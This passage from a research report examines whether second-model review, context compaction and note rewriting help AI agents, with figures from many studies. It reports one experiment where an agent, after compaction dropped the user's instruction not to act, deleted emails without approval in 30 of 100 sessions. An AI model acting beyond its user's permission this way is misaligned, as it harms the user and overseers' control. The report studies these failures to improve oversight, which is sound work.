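The formula also implies that, with a correlation of 0.25, the second model misses 48% of the errors that the first model missed (14.25 / 30), compared with 30% of errors in general. The mistakes in a briefing are likely to be of this kind, because the author model has already missed them. This is another reason to test a reviewer on mistakes made by the model it will check.

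A more accurate second reviewer can make up for some overlap in mistakes. If the first reviewer missed 30% of errors, the second missed 15%, and the correlation stayed at 0.25, 8.6% of errors would get past both. That is slightly less than the 9% that would get past two independent reviewers who each miss 30%.

Measured values are close to those in the example. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models from five families judge the same fixed claims, answering only yes or no. The models answered yes too often, so the researchers adjusted the threshold for acceptance. After that, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. Independent errors would have produced 9.3%, and correlation added 4.0 points. The average correlation was 0.25. For the two reviewers that Song combined, the formula gives a correlation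 of about 0.31 between their misses on the planted errors.

### Shared mistakes that leave a contradiction

Researchers can detect some shared mistakes without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with an opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", so that exactly one was true. They asked the models about each claim separately. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false one, whichever it is.

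If both models accept the false claim "larger" and reject the true claim "smaller", they are wrong but consistent. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell this from two models agreeing on the truth. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs of opposite claims, and in six of those they also accept the true one. A check for contradictions finds the six and misses the other four.

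At the models' ordinary threshold, 71% to 98% of shared errors left a contradiction, depending on the set of claims. After adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes too readily, the range was 30% to 78%. Much of the check's apparent success therefore came from this tendency, which a better reviewer wouldn't have.

For the Lisbon briefing, a system could ask two models separately whether the return fare is below 50 euros and whether it is 50 euros or more. If the models are guessing, they might say yes to both questions, contradicting themselves. But if both learned the old fare, they will say yes only to the first, and the check will miss the error. This check is probably better at exposing guesses than firmly learned errors.

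### Other ways to count

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they agreed 60% of the time. Choosing among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest.

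In one pair that Kim and colleagues examined, a model from Google and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement on all questions and corrected it for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common, so raw agreement makes accurate models look too similar. The correction is:

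- similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than that, and 1 means they agree completely. The full version of the score also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so a choice made with low probability counts less than one made with high probability.

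The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with their measure. If the trend continues, stronger reviewers will miss fewer errors, but a larger share of the errors they miss will be ones that other models miss too.

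Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error is its forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

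Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise, based on the correlation between their errors, which exaggerates their similarity. The errors are measured against the same outcome, so an event that surprises everyone pushes them the same way. If two forecasters pick probabilities at random between 30% and 70%, and half of the events happen, the correlation between their errors will be about 0.95, even though their forecasts are unrelated. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not the same 568 questions.

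### Why the figures can't be compared

The measures would give different numbers even for the same two models. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions and each get 100 wrong. They are both wrong on 20 questions, and on 12 of those they choose the same wrong option.

| Measure | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option, among questions both got wrong | Kim and colleagues | 60% |
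| Agreement corrected for accuracy | Goel, Strüber and colleagues | 0.10 |
| Correlation between errors | Gorbett and colleagues | 0.11 |
| Both wrong, among all questions | Gorbett and colleagues, for false claims only | 2% |

The 60% and 2% figures describe the same answers, though the first sounds alarming and the second reassuring. Spiro's measure can't be used here because it needs probability forecasts, which these models didn't give. The tasks also differ. If two models are both wrong about a true-or-false claim, they must give the same wrong answer, but on an open question they can make different mistakes.

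The formula for joint misses requires the correlation between misses. It would be wrong to insert the 60% or Spiro's 0.77 instead and conclude that a second reviewer is nearly useless. None of the four studies had a reviewer check another model's briefing, and none measured a later answer. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's text.

### Why models share mistakes

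Models learn from much of the same web text, so two of them can learn the same error, such as a wrong fare, from the same page. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models on data with a controlled amount of overlap. More overlap generally went with more similar internal representations, but the researchers did not measure whether the models made the same errors. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) compared models' outcomes in *Picking on the Same Person*. They found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while building on the same underlying model had mixed effects.

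Evidence from large language models is less direct. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that models from four competing developers erred in nearly the same directions on questions about 300 writing systems, and suggests that shared web text in their training data is the cause. That is reasonable, but the models may also have been trained in similar ways, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

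Two models are only somewhat more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base architecture. On the HuggingFace questions, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points. Unrelated models still agreed far more often than they would have by choosing at random.

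*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average error correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A preliminary analysis by Goel, Strüber and colleagues suggests that even using Mamba, an architecture unlike that of most language models, may not make errors much more diverse.

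If some questions are hard for every model, errors will cluster on them regardless of how similar the models are. Gorbett and colleagues think this explains why changing the model family helps so little. Two studies found only a small effect of difficulty. Goel, Strüber and colleagues saw slightly more similarity between models on harder questions. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among 100 people and found that it explained 7% to 14% of the accuracy that a panel of models lost through shared errors on the main dataset.

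But a question that divides people isn't necessarily hard for models. A question about a common misconception may seem easy and still mislead models. If we defined difficulty by how often models fail, using it to explain shared errors would be circular.

Some apparent shared errors can come from a habit of avoiding one answer position or from a wrong answer key. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it avoided option D, regardless of which answer was there. In a small test that accounted for such habits, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions both got wrong, about twice as often as expected. On one question, all four models in the test chose the same option against the answer key, so the key may have been wrong.

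### What agreement shows

A claim is more likely to be true when a reviewer model agrees with the author model, but by less than the reviewer's general accuracy suggests. Suppose 80 of 100 claims in a briefing are correct, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct claims and 30% of the wrong ones. It then approves 72 correct claims and six wrong ones, so 92% of the approved claims are correct. If the reviewer instead accepts 48% of the wrong claims because it tends to make the same mistakes as the author model, 88% of the approved claims are correct.

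Gorbett and colleagues found that on three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. On simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%. Half of the claims in the test were false by design, so the risk should be lower in a briefing that is mostly correct.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With k judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

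- effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so "wrong" sometimes means only that the models differed from the majority of human annotators.

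Correlations between pairs don't even determine how often three or more models fail together. Imagine a text with four errors, A, B, C and D, and three reviewers who each miss two:

- In one case, the reviewers miss A and B, A and C, and A and D. All three miss A.
- In the other, they miss A and B, A and C, and B and C. No error gets past all three.

Each pair shares exactly one miss in both cases, so the correlations are identical. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all models fail together, and measures the effect with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among their answers could have solved those problems. That failure rate, 5.2%, is about two and a half times the rate predicted from pairs.

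Disagreement between two models is more informative than agreement. If they give different return fares for the same ticket and date, at least one is wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test system that had accepted a faulty translation. The error was exposed when a second model, tried because it was cheaper, disagreed with the first. Two different outputs can both be valid, so the paper treats disagreement as a reason to investigate and recommends using verified results to settle it.

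### Which remedies work?

Choosing a reviewer from another developer helps a little, but not reliably. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs, so testing a particular pair on text like the real briefings is more useful than checking who made the models.

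External evidence addresses shared mistakes more directly. A current price list doesn't depend on what either model learned, so it can correct a fare that both would get wrong. But if several reviewers use the same outdated list, they will share a new mistake. None of the four studies tested reviewers with and without a source, so the support for this remedy comes from the retrieval experiments described earlier and from how the errors arise.

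Using probes to read a model's internal signals can also help, mainly by making the reviewer more accurate. Probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The part due to independent errors fell from 9.3 to 5.4 points, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7. The probes had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers trained them on labeled claims but did no such training for the models' ordinary answers.

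Probes can also help a reviewer who can't check every claim decide which of the claims that both models accept to look up in a source first. When Gorbett and colleagues selected the 10% of these claims with the least confident probe scores, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both models accepted.

A cheaper signal comes from having the reviewer read an answer without writing anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable a second model found each token of the first model's answer. If it gives the T tokens probabilities p₁ to p_T, then:

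- surprise = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

A two-token answer has a perplexity of 10 if its tokens have probabilities of 50% and 2%, and a perplexity of 2 if both have 50%. In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5 7B gave that year a low probability.

On MMLU, a set of general exam questions, the second model's surprise score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59% of the time. The surprise score's advantage was less consistent on trivia questions, and all the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The method requires access to token probabilities. It can catch an error that the first model makes confidently, but if the second model learned the same wrong fact, the wrong answer will get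 a low surprise score.

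## What is lost when a model keeps rewriting its context?

Repeated rewriting tends to strip exact figures, exceptions and users' standing instructions from a context, and it can add general rules that the original text didn't support. A single rewrite of a request can also lose a condition, but a long-running system rewrites its own earlier versions, so anything left out of one version stays missing unless something restores it.

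### Why small omissions add up

In a long task, an agent may repeatedly replace its history with a summary, which developers call compaction. It may also keep revising its notes on what it has learned, and some systems keep rewriting their own standing instructions. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), each later compaction works on the output of an earlier one and can only discard more information.

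If every rewrite keeps each detail with probability r, then after n rewrites:

- expected share of details left = rⁿ

If each rewrite keeps 97% of the remaining details, about 54% are left after 20 rewrites and 22% after 50. Real losses are less regular, since a model that has kept a detail five times will probably keep it again.

*KVMem* (2026) describes the problem with two different histories, H₁ and H₂, that a compactor C turns into the same summary:

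- C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose one user rules out museums, another never mentions them, and a model summarizes both conversations as "two days in Lisbon by train, under 200 euros". No later model can determine from the summary which user it is serving. A longer summary reduces the risk of losing such details but takes up more of the space that compaction was meant to free. The compactor also has to select what to keep before the user's next request arrives.

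Rewriting usually removes exact values and exceptions first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). Its example is a summary that describes a cancer drug as effective against several related enzymes but omits the measurements that distinguish them. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that summaries tend to give all facts equal weight and to overemphasise whatever the history repeats, so a preference the user stated once can disappear.

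*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that restating a history in new words can also change what seems settled or important. A travel assistant's notes might go from "no museums this time, because my son is coming" to "no museums", and then to "prefers to be outdoors". The first rewrite drops the limit to one trip, and the second turns a ban into a preference.

Some rewrites lose little. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), most models kept 92% to 100% of their calculated values through each rewrite of their working memory. Compaction helped some agents on long tasks, but agents that tended to stop early lost 8 points on short tasks, where there was little to compress.

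### A context that collapsed

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model keeps a file of useful strategies and rewrites the whole file as it works through a series of tasks. The tasks came from AppWorld, a set of errands in simulated apps such as email and file storage.

At step 60 the file had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model reached with no added context. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this *context collapse*.

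This is a single case, and the paper doesn't report how often such collapses happen. In its main results, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 65.5% on AppWorld tasks, compared with the same 63.7% baseline, so the method still helped slightly overall.

The researchers also describe a slower loss, which they call brevity bias. Methods that repeatedly improve a prompt often drift towards short, generic instructions, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". They cite GEPA, which treats brevity as a strength. It writes many versions of a prompt, tests them and develops the best ones further.

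### How ACE edits instead of rewriting

Their own system, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), stores the context as a list of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. An update works as follows:

1. The *Generator* attempts a task with the list in its context, and marks entries that were useful or misleading.
2. The *Reflector* reads the attempt and any feedback, and writes down what went right or wrong. It can refine these lessons over several rounds.
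3. The *Curator* turns the lessons into a few new entries.
4. Ordinary code adds the new entries to the list and updates the counts. It can also remove near-duplicates, which it finds by comparing embeddings.

No model rewrites the whole list, so an entry can't be lost just because a model failed to copy it. In this report's terms, the Generator is the answering model, the Reflector writes a critique, and the Curator revises the context. In the main tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so a stronger reviewer can't explain the gains.

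The table gives average scores on AppWorld. Each average combines the share of individual tasks completed with the share of scenarios (groups of related tasks) completed, on both a normal and a harder set. Some methods learned from training tasks beforehand, while others learned during the test by updating the context after attempting each task.

| Method | When it learned | Saw correct answers while learning | Average score |
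|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | – | – | 42.4% |
| GEPA | Beforehand | Yes | 46.4% |
| ACE | Beforehand | Yes | 59.4% |
| ACE | Beforehand | No | 57.2% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | No | 51.9% |
| ACE | During the test | No | 56.1% |
| ACE | Both | No | 59.5% |

The paper's main comparison uses Dynamic Cheatsheet's 51.9% and ACE's 59.5% in the last row. That version of ACE had a head start from the training tasks, so 56.1% is the fairer figure for ACE.

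Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested ACE with parts removed. It scored 55.1% without the Reflector or repeated passes over the training tasks, 56.8% with the Reflector alone, and 59.4% with both. The simplest version achieved about three-quarters of the total gain, and the Reflector, which is the separate reviewing step, added only 1.7 points.

The form of the update mattered much more. On the normal tasks, ACE averaged 70.3% with itemised edits and 56.9% when a model rewrote the whole context, compared with 53.3% without added context.

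Other researchers obtained a smaller gain with ACE. In *Combee*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran it with the same model on the same normal tasks, updating the list after each training task. It scored 58.1%, less than five points above the baseline. They may have used fewer passes or rounds of reflection, since the original ACE score fell to 61.3% with one round.

### Bad feedback produces bad lessons

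An entry that survives every update is useful only if its lesson is correct. On AppWorld, the Reflector can check whether the code ran, even without the correct answers. Two finance tests provide less feedback. In FiNER, the model labels items in company reports with one of 139 types, and in Formula, it does financial calculations.

When ACE learned during the test without correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on FiNER but rose from 67.5% to 78.5% on Formula. With correct answers, it rose to 76.7% on FiNER and 76.5% on Formula. A model may notice a faulty calculation when it rereads its work, but a wrong label can look as plausible as the right one. The decline on FiNER also depended on the model, since GPT-5.1 gained 1.7 points there under the same conditions.

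The researchers tried different Reflectors on FiNER, this time with learning beforehand. DeepSeek's accuracy was 78.3% as its own Reflector, 76.6% with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B and 78.5% with GPT-5.1. They also told a Reflector to write harmful lessons. Accuracy fell to 66.7% when it did so at every step, but was still 76.1% when it did so at every fifth step. Some bad advice in the list evidently does little harm if most of the other advice is good.

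### Instructions that disappear from summaries

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and instructed it "don't act until I tell you to". When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it. The agent then received a scripted instruction to continue, but no approval to delete anything.

Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before compaction but deleted some afterwards in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the lost instruction explains many of the deletions, but not all.

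For a larger test, the researchers wrote 15 constraints that should apply throughout a session, such as a rule to draft emails but never send them. They inserted each one at the start of 150 long histories, divided equally among chats, sessions with tools and research sessions. GPT-5.4 judged whether the constraint was still in the summary, and its judgments matched a human's in all 50 cases checked.

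The compacted texts kept 17% of the constraints on average. That average includes two methods that don't write summaries, one that keeps the last five turns and one that deletes individual tokens. Both lost nearly all the constraints. The methods that use a language model to summarise kept about 23% on average.

Results also varied widely by type of session. GPT-5.4-mini, using a prompt with a heading for the user's constraints, kept 98% in research sessions, 88% in sessions with tools and 7% in chats. The researchers had built each chat by joining about 130 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably have treated the constraint as part of an old topic.

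Constraints from real coding work were also often lost. Wang and colleagues took 126 constraints from GitHub issues that coding agents had worked on, and none of the six compaction methods they tried kept more than 28.6% of them. The effect on behaviour was harder to judge, because a model given the compacted context chose the compliant option in 80% to 86% of cases but might have chosen many of those options without the constraint.

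The summaries were short, at most about 860 tokens for 100,000 tokens of history. With 10,000-token histories, retention reached about 90% in sessions with tools. Compacting earlier may therefore help, but the system would have to compact more often. The experiment measured only one compaction at a time.

A second model gave the best results when it copied constraints instead of summarising them. As each user message arrived, a small model (9 billion parameters) added any lasting constraint to a separate list, which the system attached to the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints. A model choosing between two actions then chose the compliant one in 93% to 96% of cases, up from about 54% with the summary alone. As described, the procedure has no step for removing a constraint that the user later withdraws.

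### Lessons that become too general

Compaction mostly loses information, but rewriting notes on past experience can also produce false advice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using puzzles in which a model has to find the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes, then had the model derive general lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles.

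When GPT-5.4 derived the lessons in one pass over all the solutions, it still solved nearly every puzzle. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 54% by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but its results show that this was the share solved.)

The fall from 100% exaggerates the harm because the researchers selected puzzles that the model had already solved, and it would probably have failed some of them on a second try even without notes. They later ran ten repeats on a wider set of 33 puzzles. Accuracy averaged 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The 20-point loss is still far larger than the variation between runs.

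Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify three causes:

- The model combined lessons from different kinds of task.
- It dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In a simulated house, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first.
- When it kept seeing similar puzzles, it learned their surface features and then failed on simple variations.

A single bad entry can lower an agent's success rate. In a simulated shop, one entry led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and the agent succeeded more often after the researchers deleted that entry.

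They also varied what GPT-5.4 could do to its notes during 400 updates, and tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same kinds:

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Work without notes | 38.6% |
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
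| Use the original solutions instead of lessons | 76.6% |

Notes helped in every version, but the original solutions helped most. Deleting entries helped, while rewriting them seems to have caused harm. Hiding old entries stopped early mistakes from influencing new entries but also produced many duplicates. When each update covered eight puzzles, the notes eventually outgrew the model's context window.

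The three middle rows appear to come from single runs, and the score for rewriting had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across runs. The difference between 43.2% and 50.0% could therefore be due to chance, although the larger differences are less likely to be. The original solutions were also known to be correct, whereas a real system would often have only its own attempts.

More capable agents had similar trouble when they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without notes. With notes, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 updates. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40% without notes, peaked at 58% with them and ended at 48%, so its notes still helped at the end. A peak is the highest of several noisy scores, so some decline from it is likely even if the notes don't get worse. GPT-5.5's final score is stronger evidence that the notes got worse, because it was 10 points below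 its score without notes.

ACE's itemised entries didn't fully solve the problem either. In four repeats, GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of the household tasks without notes, 75.3% with ACE and 91.1% with records of individual attempts, which the system had shortened but never merged into general lessons. Results on AppWorld were mixed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best there with ACE.

### Is it enough to ask for detail?

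*Combee* gives some evidence on whether it is enough to tell the model to keep specific details. Li and colleagues prompted the Curator to make specific, actionable additions and not to regenerate the whole list. They then changed how many reflections it had to process at once.

On Formula, when the batch size rose from one reflection to 100, the final list shrank from 264 entries to 21 and accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.5%. On FiNER, the list shrank from 246 entries to 11 as the batches grew, and accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.6%. Truncation wasn't the cause, because the reflections all fitted in the model's context window. Generic reminders replaced precise advice about rounding and special cases. Itemised edits protect entries already on the list, but a lesson is still lost if the Curator never writes it down.

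The same prompt also told the Curator to be concise and to prefer quality to quantity, so this isn't a clean test of the instruction. Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test, adding a request to preserve every lasting user constraint, with its conditions and details, and changing nothing else. In the chats, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% with one summarising model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another, but both still lost most of the constraints.

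Li and colleagues' solution is to give the Curator less to process in each call. Combee divides n reflections into about √n groups, has the Curator write an update for each group, and then merges the updates. It also includes every reflection twice and shuffles them, so that one unlucky grouping is less likely to lose a lesson. The table gives ACE's average scores on the normal AppWorld tasks:

| Reflections per update | Size of the final list | Average score |
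|---|---|---|
| No added context | – | 53.3% |
| 1 | 1,578 tokens | 58.1% |
| 10 | 2,329 tokens | 65.4% |
| 40 | 526 tokens | 55.7% |
| 40, with Combee | 6,887 tokens | 65.8% |

A list of 2,329 tokens worked almost as well as one of 6,887, so a longer list is not automatically better. Summarising the reflections before merging them did worse than keeping them intact. On Formula, ACE scored 72.5% with two levels of summaries, compared with 82.5% to 85.5% with Combee in different runs.

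### Rewriting, editing or keeping the original

Full rewriting suits a short context, or a task that needs only a brief instruction. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the example of puzzles that a single reusable rule can solve. A rewrite can also make a text consistent by correcting an error, such as a wrong fare, and everything based on it in one pass.

Itemised edits are safer for a long list of independent facts or lessons, but they can leave contradictions. Adding "the return fare is 70 euros" doesn't remove an older entry that gives 30, and a program that removes duplicates by comparing their wording might keep the wrong one. The system therefore needs a way to replace or delete outdated entries and find other entries that depend on them.

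Keeping the original protects against lost details and false generalisations, if the original is sound. But it takes up space, and the answering model may overlook what matters in it. When Wang and colleagues gave a model the full history with the constraint at the start, it chose the compliant action in only 59% to 71% of cases. It did much better with a short summary followed by a separate list of constraints. A good arrangement would put the user's exact conditions next to the summary and store the rest of the history where the model can search it.

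*Wait...what was I doing?* points out that an agent has little reason to search for missing material if nobody tells it what compaction removed. The paper adds that a summary can label the statements it carries over as earlier claims rather than verified facts. For the Lisbon trip, the summary could mark the fare as unconfirmed and note that the full timetable is in the stored history.

None of these experiments had a reviewer model compare the old context with its rewritten version before the new version replaced it. Such a check could begin with ordinary code that rejects any rewrite that suddenly shrinks the text, which would have stopped the fall from 18,282 tokens to 122. A reviewer could then look for each of the user's conditions and the important figures, and restore the original wording of any that are missing. It should work from the original context each time, because comparing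 with only the previous summary can't recover what an earlier rewrite lost.

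## What does a second pass cost, and when is it worth paying for?

A second pass is worthwhile when the benefit of preventing wrong answers outweighs both the expense of the review and the harm from the good answers it spoils. Reviewing every context often isn't worthwhile. In several recent experiments, using the same amount of computing for a longer first attempt, extra samples or a stronger model helped as much or more. Review is easier to justify when a system checks only the contexts that show signs of trouble.

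### A decision rule

The rule needs five quantities:

- e is the chance that the unreviewed context leads to a wrong answer.
- d is the chance that review fixes such a context.
- h is the chance that review spoils a good context.
- L is the loss from a wrong answer.
- k is the cost of the review, in the same units as L.

Review pays when:

- L × (ed − (1 − e)h) > k

The part in brackets is the change in accuracy, as in Chen and colleagues' formula for revising every answer, except that d stood for damage there and stands for repair here. Suppose e is 0.10, d is 0.50 and h is 0.03. Out of 100 contexts, 10 would lead to wrong answers, and review fixes five of them. It also spoils 2.7 of the other 90, so it prevents a net 2.3 wrong answers. At 2 cents per review, the 100 reviews cost $2, so review is worth paying for when a wrong answer costs more than about 87 cents.

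When h is 0.06, review spoils 5.4 good contexts and adds a net 0.4 wrong answers, so it would not be worth using even if it were free. The break-even value of h is ed / (1 − e), or about 0.056.

Counting every context that contains an error can overestimate e, because some errors don't make the final answer wrong. In the earlier example of 100 briefings, ten contained the wrong fare but only four plans went over budget because of it, so e was 0.04. With d at 0.50 and h at 0.03, reviewing those briefings would add a net 0.9 or so wrong answers.

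False alarms can count towards either h or k. If the reviewer flags a correct fare and looks it up, the false alarm adds only time and expense. If the reviewer deletes the fare and the plan then goes wrong, the false alarm has spoiled a good context.

### Tokens and waiting time

A reviewer has to read text that another model has just written, and often writes out a full new version. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, measured this for 48 pairs of open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each reviewing the other's answers. They calculated the cost of each call as:

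- cost = number of parameters × (tokens read + tokens written)

Answering and reviewing together cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as one answer from the stronger model in the pair. On average, the first answer was longer than everything the reviewer would have read and written if it had answered alone. The reviewer also still wrote 80% to 100% as much as it would have alone. Small edits like ACE's reduce how much the reviewer has to write, but not how much it has to read.

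Checking each step separately uses far more tokens. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that restates an answer as a chain of steps and has judge models check them. The system used 71,628 input tokens and 44,761 output tokens per problem, compared with 795 and 5,284 for a single answer.

Review also delays the answer, particularly when one check has to wait for another. In the workflow that *FastDC* (2026) speeds up, a model checks one fact at a time and may edit the text after each check. The system starts the next check early and keeps the result if the text hasn't changed in the meantime. If the model changes a year from 1997 to 1998, for example, it has to repeat a location check that began with the old text. For the Lisbon briefing, separate calls could look up the fare and the timetable at the same time, since neither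 call needs to read the briefing.

Rewriting a request takes time, but a simpler request can save some of that time by shortening the later reasoning. With the trained rewriter in *Rewrite What Matters* (2026), the median query took 4.2 seconds and 95% finished within 8.3 seconds. Its average time was the lowest of the methods compared, partly because of this shorter reasoning.

### The same budget without a reviewer

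A reviewed system uses more computation than an unreviewed one, and more computation often improves answers by itself. A fair test therefore lets the unreviewed system use the same amount of computation in another way. For a briefing, the author model could think for longer or write several versions, or a stronger model could write the briefing. The money saved by skipping the review could also go towards a current price list.

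In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared several methods with repeated sampling, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is used. On 150 competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 66.7% right in one attempt, writing an average of 543 tokens. Three rounds of Self-Refine used 2,627 tokens and also scored 66.7%. Repeated sampling scored 73.0% with the same number of tokens as Self-Refine.

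In Mirzaei's 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling when the models wrote the same number of tokens. In ten comparisons, the method was reliably worse, and all ten involved a model inspecting its own output. Counting only the tokens written favors methods that reread a lot of text. The comparisons used small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and covered only mathematics.

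Repeated sampling has to be adapted for context. If the answering model runs eight times with the same briefing, most of the answers may repeat the briefing's wrong fare. A better comparison would have the author model write several briefings independently and the answering model use a different one each time. That still wouldn't help if the author model had learned the wrong fare.

Zhang and Shrestha compared review with a single call to the stronger model. When Qwen3 8B reviewed Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics answers, accuracy was 33.2 points higher than when Llama worked alone. But Qwen would have scored 6.4 points higher still by answering the questions itself. Only nine of the 96 combinations of author and reviewer beat the stronger model working alone.

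The reviewers tended to follow the answer they were given. On questions that the reviewer could answer correctly alone but the other model got wrong, the final answer was right only 40% of the time when the stronger model reviewed and 17% when the weaker one did. Choosing between two independent answers worked better. A small classifier trained to make this choice scored 1.2 points above the stronger model alone, at 1.9 times its cost. When the stronger model reviewed the weaker one, the final answers scored 3.0 points below the stronger model alone, at 2.8 times its cost.

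The classifier had to be trained on questions with known answers. Choosing the answer with the higher average token probability, which doesn't require such questions, scored 3.7 points lower than the stronger model alone. The main tests were run with the models' extended reasoning switched off. In two mathematics tests with reasoning on, review still scored about 3 points lower than the reviewer working alone.

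These were finished answers, and a reviewer may be less likely to follow a briefing that contains no answer. But if a stronger model is available to review the briefing, an experiment should also test having that model write it.

Gupta and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between step-by-step checking and repeated sampling. Their system accepted 35% of attempts at 100 graduate-level science questions, and 87.6% of the accepted answers were correct. With the same number of output tokens, a model could answer each question eight times, or 19 times if input tokens also counted toward the budget. With eight answers per question, keeping the 35 questions with the strongest agreement gave 82.9% correct. The difference is 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5.

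Some of the money went to answers that were never checked. In a separate run, the system completed 88 problems, but 52 never reached a judge because it had failed to turn the answer into a valid chain of steps. Anyone who saw only that the system had declined these answers could have mistaken the failures for careful rejections.

Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, gave Qwen3 4B either a second call to check its answer or more room for the first attempt. The check had to include at least two tests of the answer, such as substituting it back into the problem. In the selective version, a small classifier decided which answers to check. The token counts cover everything the models read and wrote:

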